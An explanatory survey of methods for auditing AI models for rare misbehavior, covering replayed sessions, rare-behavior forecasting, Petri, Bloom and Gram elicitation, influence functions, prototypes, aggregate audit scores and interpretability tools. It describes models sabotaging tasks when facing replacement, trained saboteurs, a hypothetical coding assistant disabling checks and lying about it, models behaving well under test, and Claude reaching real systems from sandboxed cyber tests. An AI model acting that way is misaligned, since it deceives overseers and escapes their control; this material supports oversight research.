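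Agents are also harder to simulate because they act on files and services that keep changing. The team used about 120,000 coding agent sessions from OpenAI's own employees and had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then had another model pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, while random guessing would give 50%. A simulation of this quality might reveal the coding assistant disabling a check.

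#### Using public conversations

Outside auditors don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had the newer models write new replies in 100,000 of them. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

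In a companion analysis with more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the others. WildChat's conversations are mostly short chats, so an auditor should not rely on them to estimate how often a coding assistant disables checks.

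### Estimating what the sample does not contain

A transcript that ends well shows the overseer only that the assistant behaved this time. The same session might go badly once in a thousand replays. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to predict failures that no test has yet produced. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's response to it shows a given behavior.

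Most queries have very low elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few highest ones. The method looks at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. Write *q* for a query's elicitation probability, and give the query the score

ψ = −log(−log *q*).

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums and minimums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line at the top end:

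log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative.

To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, set *S*(ψ) to 1/*n* and solve:

ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Converting the score back into a probability gives

*Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

This is the forecast for the most dangerous query among *n*. Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in a small test and then substitute a much larger *n*.

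Suppose the coding assistant's worst session in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^4, and its worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10^3. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in sessions. It would be 2.25 for the worst session in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 180, and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 1 in 49. The overseer could predict this without having seen the assistant disable a check in any ordinary run, but she would need to measure small probabilities, either by replaying sessions many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular outputs.

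Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

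The study also tested multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The queries in these tests were system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The average error was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 in the more important tests, where no prompt in the small sample had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad answer.

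A forecast that is accurate only to within a factor of ten can still be useful for deciding whether to release a model. The bigger limitation is that somebody has to name the behavior before measuring its probability. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model. Finally, the tests extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the sample size, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives.

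#### Low-probability estimation

A year earlier, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They worked with three tiny language models and a very simple behavior, choosing one particular next token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on more than 4 billion random inputs. They then tested how close each estimation method could get with only 65,536 runs.

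One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution where the behavior is more common and then corrects for the change. If an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in the original distribution and *q*(*x*) in the new one, each occurrence of the behavior counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. The average over all draws then estimates the behavior's rate in the original distribution.

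An overseer can use a simple version of this on the coding assistant. Checks fail in a tenth of its sessions, including all the bad ones. If she samples only sessions with a failed check, the rate of bad sessions is 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 sessions give her a 95% chance of seeing one. She then divides the rate she finds by ten to get the rate for all sessions. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling to help Deployment Simulation find rarer failures. It helps only if the overseer has some idea of which sessions are more likely to be bad.

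The other approach, activation extrapolation, used the models' internal activations, without needing an input that caused the behavior. In the better version, Wu and Hilton recorded the model's last activation for each of many random inputs and split each activation into two uncorrelated parts. They paired every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent, which turned 65,536 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that would produce the target token.

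Importance sampling gave the best estimates, though both approaches beat ordinary random sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in using activations, because some behaviors are too hard to trigger by searching. A model could misbehave only in response to a code that nobody can guess, for example. But their method is still far from being able to help with disabled checks. It treats the words of an input as independent of each other and estimates the probability of a single token, whereas hiding a disabled check takes a series of actions.

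### Cases that auditors elicit on purpose

Auditors can create situations that invite misbehavior instead of waiting for it to turn up. Anthropic's Petri automates this. A researcher writes a seed, which is a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then talks with the target model, playing the user and making up the tools' responses. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else, or write the opening of the target's reply. A judge model then scores the transcript. *Petri*, which describes the first release, reports that 111 seeds run on 14 models elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with harmful requests.

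Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seeds and ran each one with two auditors, for a total of 362 transcripts per model. An overseer who read 362 random sessions of the coding assistant would have less than a 4% chance of seeing a disabled check. She would probably have a much better chance with a handful of seeds about failing tests and impatient users.

The cost is that nobody knows how often such situations come up in real use. The rate of a behavior is a sum over situations:

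rate = Σ P(situation) × P(misbehavior in that situation).

Elicitation helps with only the second factor. Suppose an auditor puts the coding assistant under heavy pressure to pass a failing check, and the assistant disables the check in 10% of trials. If one real session in 1,000 involves that much pressure, these situations account for 100 bad sessions in a million. If one in 100,000 does, they account for one. In importance sampling terms, the auditor has changed the distribution without knowing *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so cannot correct the result.

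Anthropic advises using Petri's scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary choice of how many seeds could elicit each behavior. Sheahan and Carroll found that the comparisons hold up well. They had a grader look for any misalignment in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and ranked 11 models by the results. Of the 55 possible pairs, 53 came out in the same order as in Petri's published scores. They suggest the rankings may agree because ordinary chats carry a broad signal about safety, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common failures instead of the rare, serious ones its seeds are meant to elicit.

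*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures one behavior at a time. One stage works out what the researcher means by the behavior, the next invents scenarios, another plays them out, and the last scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. Bloom's "elicitation rate" is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. This is not the rate of the behavior in ordinary use, because a model wrote the scenarios to bring the behavior out.

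Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models instructed to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from ordinary models. In the remaining case, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much as the altered one. The best judge model's scores also agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts. But the results depended on which model played the user. When the altered model was supposed to grow steadily more peppy, its score differed from the ordinary model's by about six points with most user models, but by one point with GPT-5.

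Google DeepMind built Gram to reduce the pressure that auditors put on a model. It is an extension of Petri that tests for sabotage by coding and research agents in 17 scenarios. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Petri's usual auditors often nudged the target model toward misbehavior and sometimes wrote misaligned reasoning into the start of its reply. With Gram, researchers can instead instruct the auditor only to simulate the setting and watch. Under that instruction, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. When the auditor tried to provoke them, they did so in up to 8%.

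Gram also has an investigator agent that rebuilds a bad episode and changes one detail at a time. In one scenario, a model was summarizing a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace the model. It sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) report in *Gram* that sabotage tended to fall close to zero in more realistic settings without nudges.

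The elicited cases still have some value, since real users sometimes say threatening or strange things too, but the 2–3% figure describes behavior in 17 invented scenarios. Making scenarios more natural can also hide faults. After Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehavior in Petri less obvious, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably just overlooked the opportunity.

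Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to measure how widespread it is across scenarios. To learn how often the behavior occurs in actual use, an overseer also needs to run a grader on real or replayed sessions, using a rubric she can write from the elicited transcript. Petri might show her that the coding assistant can disable a check and lie about it, but she would still have to read some of the 10,089 flagged sessions to learn that it does so once in 10,000.

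## What do representative cases and audit summaries leave out?

An overseer who has sampled or elicited thousands of transcripts can read only a few, so she needs a rule for choosing them. She can look at the cases nearest to one she already has, prototypes, influential training examples, or the cases a grader scored worst. With some of these rules, she will almost never see a rare fault, even when the collection contains one.

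### Nearest neighbors and influential examples

Suppose the overseer has found one session in which the coding assistant disabled a check. A nearest-neighbor search, which returns the sessions with the most similar embeddings, may find others in which it did the same, but she can't use it to find what in the training data led to the first.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approached that question with a technique from statistics. They ask how an output would change if a particular training example had been absent. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so they calculate the effect of giving an example slightly more weight. For a training example *z* and an output *t*, the influence is

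I(*z*, *t*) = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L(*z*) lists how the loss on *z* changes with each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it shows which way training on *z* pushes them. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the push larger in directions where changing the parameters raises the average training loss only slightly. Multiplying by ∇L(*t*) converts the change in the parameters into a change in the loss on *t*. If the result is negative, giving *z* more weight in training would make *t* more likely. With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes the loss on *t* by about −I(*z*, *t*)/*n*.

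A training example can be similar to a test case and still influence the model toward the wrong answer. When Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognize another 7. Examples that the model fits badly also tend to have more influence, so a single odd one can rank near the top when examples are sorted by influence, which is useful to someone tracing a rare behavior.

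The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. When Koh and Liang removed examples from a simple digit classifier's training data and retrained it, the effects closely matched the formula's predictions. Large language models do not satisfy the assumption, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that their influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training data.

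In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most influential training examples are related to the behavior they are meant to explain. They trained small language models in pairs, one on a full body of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, such as the capital of a country. They kept the test items that only the first model got right. For each item, they ranked the training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than an incorrect one.

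For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it. The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where a plain keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other sentences were still loosely relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". But in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names involved, so a sentence offered to explain why the model knows the capital of France might mention Paris but not France. The models were small, so larger ones may behave differently, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once.

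One suspected cause is starting from a single output, which favors training examples with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead measure influence on a feature, such as a direction in the activations that represents "evil" behavior. They fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half of the examples had faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code, then removed the examples with the highest influence scores and retrained. Removing examples by their influence on the feature reduced evil behavior more than the other methods they tried.

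A simpler version only measures how far each example's activations point in the chosen direction. It was about 20 times faster and in many settings did about as well as ordinary influence functions. An overseer who has thought of the trait and found a direction for it can use this version without starting from a bad output. But the test was also easy because half of each dataset was faulty, so it is weak evidence about whether the method could find ten bad examples in a million.

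### Prototypes

An overseer who has no bad session to investigate and no particular suspicion might ask for prototypes, or representative cases. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, a well-known method for choosing them. It looks for a small set of cases whose distribution matches that of the whole collection as closely as possible.

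The method starts from a similarity function *k*(*x*, *y*), usually one that equals 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as they become more different. Let the collection be *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and let S be a set of *m* prototypes. The objective, as Jitkrittum (2017) sets it out in slides on the paper, is to choose S to maximize

J(S) = (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *s*) − (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*s*, *s*′),

where *s* and *s*′ range over the prototypes. The first term is high when the prototypes resemble many cases in the collection. The second lowers the total when the prototypes resemble each other. The program starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that raises J the most. Under certain conditions on *k*, this simple search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

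Maximizing J is the same as minimizing the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²). A similarity function of this kind implicitly places each case at a point in a high-dimensional space. MMD is the distance between the average point of the whole collection and the average point of the prototypes.

This makes it easy to work out what happens to a rare behavior. Suppose a share *e* of the sessions comes from a different distribution, and the rest are ordinary. Write μ for an average point. The average of everything is then

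μ(all) = (1 − *e*) μ(ordinary) + *e* μ(rare).

Now take a set of prototypes that matches the ordinary sessions perfectly and leaves out the rare ones. The gap between the collection and the prototypes is

μ(all) − μ(ordinary) = *e* [μ(rare) − μ(ordinary)],

and squaring its length gives

MMD² = *e*² ‖μ(rare) − μ(ordinary)‖².

In the coding example, *e* is 1/10,000, so *e*² is 10⁻⁸. With the usual similarity function, the squared distance on the right is at most 2, however strange the bad sessions are. Leaving out every disabled check therefore adds at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ to a quantity the program is meant to bring close to zero.

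Including a bad session would make the score worse. Suppose one of 20 prototypes is a session with a disabled check, and the other 19 still match the ordinary sessions perfectly. Disabled checks then make up 5% of the prototypes but only 0.01% of the sessions. If the bad sessions are all alike, the factor *e*² becomes (0.05 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0025, which is roughly 250,000 times larger than before. On these assumptions, including one bad session would improve the match only if the set had more than 5,000 prototypes.

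Other ways of choosing prototypes are less extreme. One that Poché and colleagues describe, k-medoids, groups the data into clusters and uses an actual case as the center of each. If the method minimizes the average distance from each case to its nearest center, the penalty for leaving out the rare sessions is *e* times their distance, instead of *e*² times its square. But when *e* is one ten-thousandth, that penalty is still very small, and the program could probably reduce the average more by splitting a large group of bug fixes in two. In *UniPROT*, Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues argue that existing selection methods can favor majority classes and choose poor prototypes for minority ones. Their alternative gives every prototype equal weight. However, a minority class is usually far larger than one session in 10,000.

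### Do criticisms repair the gap?

Kim and colleagues knew that prototypes leave things out, and their paper argues that prototypes alone are rarely enough. MMD-critic therefore also selects "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, it calculates for each case *x*

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *xᵢ*) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *s*).

The first part is the average similarity of *x* to the whole collection, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent cases like *x*, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent them. The method picks criticisms for which the absolute value of *f* is large.

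This works for reasonably large groups. Suppose two sessions have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If edits to configuration files make up 2% of the assistant's sessions and have no prototype, *f* is 0.02 for each of these sessions, and one is likely to appear among the criticisms.

For the 100 disabled checks, *f* is only 0.0001 (100/1,000,000) even if they are all alike, and 0.000001 if each is unlike any other session. The configuration edits score 200 times higher than the disabled checks if the checks are alike, and 20,000 times higher if they are not. An isolated session resembles no other session in the collection and none of the prototypes, so both parts of *f* are close to zero, and by this measure the prototypes represent it almost perfectly.

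MMD-critic also adds a term that helps somewhat by favoring criticisms that differ from each other. The term is the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix. For two criticisms with similarity *s*, it equals log(1 − *s*²). An isolated session has a similarity of about 0 to everything else, so it incurs no penalty. Another configuration edit with a similarity of 0.2 to one already chosen would incur a penalty of 0.04, more than the 0.02 it gains from *f*. Once MMD-critic has chosen criticisms from the larger groups, it can start to choose isolated sessions.

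Jitkrittum asks what would happen without this term. Isolated cases would almost never appear. But even with the term, the method can't distinguish a dangerous isolated case from a harmless one. If 5,000 of the million sessions are isolated and 100 of those are disabled checks, about one in 50 of the isolated sessions it picks will be a disabled check. That estimate is optimistic, because a well-hidden disabled check that resembles a bug fix isn't isolated.

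When Kim and colleagues ran the method on pictures of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, dogs in motion and a black-and-white photograph. They describe the costumed dogs as unusual but potentially frequent, which fits the calculation above. One reviewer for NIPS (2016), which published the paper, thought the criticism step looked like outlier detection and objected that the paper did not compare it with existing outlier-detection methods. The comparison would have been useful, since a method built to find outliers would rank an isolated session high from the start.

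The evidence that criticisms help people is also thin. In a pilot study, four participants assigned each new picture to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen pictures. Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later reported a mean score of 53.2% with MMD-critic's prototypes alone and 50.6% with criticisms included, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about 3 points. Both studies tested how well people understand ordinary categories, and neither included a rare fault to find.

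### An audit with three saboteurs

Ranking by a grader's score avoids part of this problem, because a grader can give a disabled check a bad score whether it is the only one in the collection or one of thousands. The evidence can still be lost if someone condenses the scores into an average or a short report.

Anthropic saw this happen in a blind test of its own pre-release audit. The company uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and help assess other models, so a model intent on sabotage could damage its successors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the audit would detect such a model.

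The researchers prepared five models, two benign and three saboteurs, from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. One benign model was that version unchanged, and the other had further training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, a text about how the model should behave. To make the saboteurs, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, deleted the instructions and the private reasoning from the resulting transcripts, and trained on the rest. They trained one saboteur on flagrant sabotage and the other two on sabotage meant to be hard to notice, although some of it was obvious. They also trained one of those two on invented documents that described its behavior and gave it a motive. The researchers called all three saboteurs "overt" because they trained none of them to hide from auditors.

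Tests before the audit confirmed that the training had worked. Graders never found flagrant sabotage by the benign models, but they sometimes found it in the saboteurs' responses to Anthropic's coding tasks. On coding tasks from outside users, the two subtler saboteurs committed flagrant sabotage less than 1% of the time.

The audit used Anthropic's internal version of Petri with the same settings as a real pre-release audit and generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. The auditing agent scored and summarized each transcript, averaged the scores for each model, and wrote an overall report. Sam Bowman, who also reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

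Working alone, the agent caught only the flagrant saboteur. Its report on that model included clear examples of sabotage, and the model's average scores were clearly higher in the relevant categories. Its reports on the two subtler saboteurs did not mention sabotage, and those models' average scores looked like those of the benign models.

Bowman identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each benign model below 50%. The additional evidence came from reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behavior. Scores for unprompted bizarre behavior were especially useful. For all three saboteurs, he found several cases of open sabotage, most of them in coding tasks.

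#### How the flags vanished

According to Treutlein and colleagues, the agent's scores and summaries for single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But when the agent combined the results from thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehavior of other kinds, it left the incriminating summaries out of the overall report, and the high scores did not noticeably raise the averages.

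Simple arithmetic shows why an average is so insensitive. Suppose a model has 2,100 transcripts, and ten of them score 9 on a 10-point scale instead of 2. The mean rises by

10 × (9 − 2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.03.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of 2,100 scores varies by about 0.03 from chance alone, so the effect of the ten transcripts on the mean would be undetectable. About 28 transcripts would have to change in this way for the difference between two such models to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors.

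Companies still tend to lead with overall audit results. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioral audit, and in September it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of results for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives a misaligned-behavior score of about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. If that score is a plain mean, it could come from a model whose transcripts all scored between 1 and 2, or from one that scored 10 in 4% of its transcripts and 1 in the rest. An overseer worried about rare sabotage would also want to see the worst transcripts.

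#### How far the result extends

The benign models were unusually erratic, which made the audit harder. One gave a clearly false report while it was supposed to be monitoring another system. Treutlein and colleagues say that all three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores if the benign models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5. Average scores can therefore be enough when benign models behave very well. But relying on this is risky, because an auditor doesn't know beforehand how a new model will misbehave in general.

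Other conditions made the audit easier. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Some stated their goals when the auditor wrote the start of their replies, or in private reasoning that the auditor could read. These methods may not work on a model that acquired such goals in another way, but the auditor found open sabotage by every saboteur without relying on those statements.

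The largest limitation is that the saboteurs did not try to avoid detection. A model that recognized the audit as a test could behave well throughout, leaving no incriminating transcript to rank. A model could also do slightly poor work that looks like honest error. Treutlein and colleagues expect that auditors would then have to compare average performance across many tasks, which they have not seen their auditing agents do well. The test is good evidence that reading the top transcripts can recover what a summary loses, but with one auditor and five models, it is only weak evidence of how often this will happen.

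### Mean, maximum, top-*k* or count

An audit can report its scores in several ways. The table compares three invented models with 2,100 transcripts each:

- The steady model scores 2 every time.
- The erratic model scores 5 in 300 transcripts and 9 in one, which might be a grader's mistake. It scores 2 in the others.
- The saboteur scores 9 in ten transcripts and 2 in the others.

| Reporting rule | Steady model | Erratic model | Saboteur |
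|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.03 |
| Maximum | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Average of the top ten | 2.0 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Number scoring 8 or more | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The saboteur's mean score makes it look almost as safe as the steady model and considerably safer than the erratic one. The maximum reveals the saboteur but doesn't distinguish it from a model with a single odd score. The last two rules both separate it clearly.

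Donoho and Jin (2004) study this comparison in general terms in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. They consider *n* independent scores that mostly follow a bell curve, with a small share shifted upward, but not far enough to stand out reliably from the highest ordinary scores. If fewer than about √*n* scores are shifted, adding up all the evidence cannot reveal them, even when *n* is very large. If fewer than about the fourth root of *n* are shifted, checking only the highest score works as well as any other method. Between those two numbers, counting the scores above a well-chosen threshold can detect shifts that checking only the highest score would miss.

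For the coding assistant's 1,000,000 sessions, the two numbers are 1,000 and about 32. The 100 bad sessions fall between them, so the mean fails and counting works slightly better than the maximum. By Donoho and Jin's formulas, counting works once the bad sessions score about 2.15 standard deviations above the ordinary ones, and the maximum works at about 2.22. If 1,000 sessions were bad, the maximum would still need a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, while counting could succeed with a much smaller one. These figures are only a guide, because the formulas describe what happens as the number of sessions grows without limit and assume that scores follow a bell curve, which a grader's scores on a 10-point scale do not.

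A count means little without something to compare it with. Donoho and Jin retell the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Their method, which they call higher criticism after Tukey's phrase, counts the results beyond many thresholds. It compares each count with what chance would produce and keeps the largest surplus, measured in standard deviations. An auditor could get the expected counts by running a model she already trusts on the same seeds.

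The threshold should usually be strict. The grader for disabled checks flagged about 10,000 ordinary sessions and 90 bad ones, so the surplus was smaller than the chance variation. Suppose a stricter threshold flags only 30 of the bad sessions but just 10 ordinary ones. The overseer would expect about 10 flags from a harmless assistant, give or take 3, and she would have 40, which she could read in less than four hours. The stricter threshold misses 70 bad sessions. That would matter if she wanted to estimate how often the assistant disables checks, but not if she only wanted to learn whether it does. Similarly, in Donoho and Jin's model, when the shift is fairly small, the most informative threshold is twice as far out as the typical shifted score, because ordinary scores become rare faster than shifted ones.

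Reading the top *k* transcripts, as Bowman did, lets the reader see what the model did and judge it without a baseline. It also limits the harm from grader mistakes. If 30 harmless transcripts score as high as ten bad ones, and the auditor reads a random 20 of the 40, the chance that she sees none of the bad ones is about 0.02%. However, a more common fault may fill the top of the list. If 500 transcripts score 9 for flattery, a list of the top 20 for general misconduct may contain only flattery. Separate lists for each kind of misconduct reduce this risk, and a list of the strangest transcripts can catch faults that fit no category.

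The mean is still worth reporting, because it can reveal a model that does slightly worse work everywhere but has no transcript bad enough to rank among the worst. Reports should show it beside the worst transcripts, but an overseer who has time for only one should read the transcripts if she is mainly worried about rare misconduct.

None of these rules can find a transcript that was never in the pool. In 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. SecurityWeek reports in *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents but missed a separate batch of affected transcripts, and a wider search found a fourth. For the wider search, Anthropic scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and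 then had Claude review all 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Scoring those four transcripts 9 instead of 2 would raise the average over the 9.2 million by only 0.000003.

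## What can features and circuits reveal that outputs do not?

If a model recognizes that an audit is a test and behaves well throughout, its transcripts will contain no bad behavior, but its activations might show that it recognized the test. Feature-based methods differ in how much of this information they can recover. The simplest use only the prompt, while others translate activations into English.

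### Dividing credit among the inputs

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the input features as the members and the change in the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose an overseer has found a session in which the coding assistant disabled a check. She suspects that three features of the session mattered:

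- D: the user demanded a passing build within the hour.
- F: the check had already failed three times.
- E: the assistant could edit the file containing the check.

She replays the session many times with every combination of these features. With all three, the assistant disables the check in 30% of replays. It does so in 9% with D and E, in 6% with F and E, in 3% with E alone, and never without E.

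To calculate the Shapley values, she adds the features one at a time, notes how much the rate rises at each step, and averages each feature's rise over the six possible orders. The table gives each rise in percentage points.

| Order | Rise from D | Rise from F | Rise from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, F, E | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| F, D, E | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| F, E, D | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| E, D, F | 6 | 21 | 3 |
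| E, F, D | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 9 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

In general, let *v*(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before *i*.

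The values always add up to the total change, here 30 points, which is why people call the method additive. But they don't show how the features combine. F's value is only a quarter of the total, yet removing F alone would cut the rate from 30% to 9%. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP tests only some of them when there are many features.

The overseer could have learned all of this from outputs by editing the prompt and watching what changed. She also needed the bad session to begin with.

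### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

An SAE takes in one activation and gives out a short list of active features. For an activation *x*, it computes a strength *fⱼ* for each feature *j* in its dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *fⱼdⱼ*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *dⱼ* is the direction, of length 1, that stands for feature *j*. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimize the average, over many activations, of

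‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fⱼ*.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second grows with each active feature, which keeps the list of active features short. An activation of several thousand numbers might be represented by a hundred active features from a dictionary of a million.

An attribution graph shows how features lead to one another. It takes in a prompt and one output token, and gives out a diagram of the features that contributed to that token. The weight of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

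A(*s* → *t*) = *fₛ* × ∂*fₜ*/∂*fₛ*.

If *s* has a strength of 4, and each unit of *s* raises *t* by 0.5, the arrow from *s* to *t* has a weight of 2. Researchers remove the weak arrows and group similar features. The resulting diagram is their description of the circuit.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 finished a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second line, so the plan was not yet visible in the output.

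### Translating activations into text

SAE features still need labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that avoids this step by turning one activation into a few short paragraphs.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average reconstruction loss:

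L = E ‖*h* − R(V(*h*))‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor recovers the activation more accurately. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6–0.8.

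The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments without preparatory training, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as their FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

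The Jacobian lens is a simpler way to get words out of an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, defines it with an average derivative over a thousand prompts:

J = E [∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)].

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. When a model reads buggy code, for example, the list can show that the model has detected the bug. The lens handles only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards some of the noise.

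Outside tests of the lens have had mixed results. A commentary published by Anthropic includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that an older, simpler method beat the lens at every layer of one small model and at 22 of 23 layers of a larger one.

### Testing a causal claim by steering

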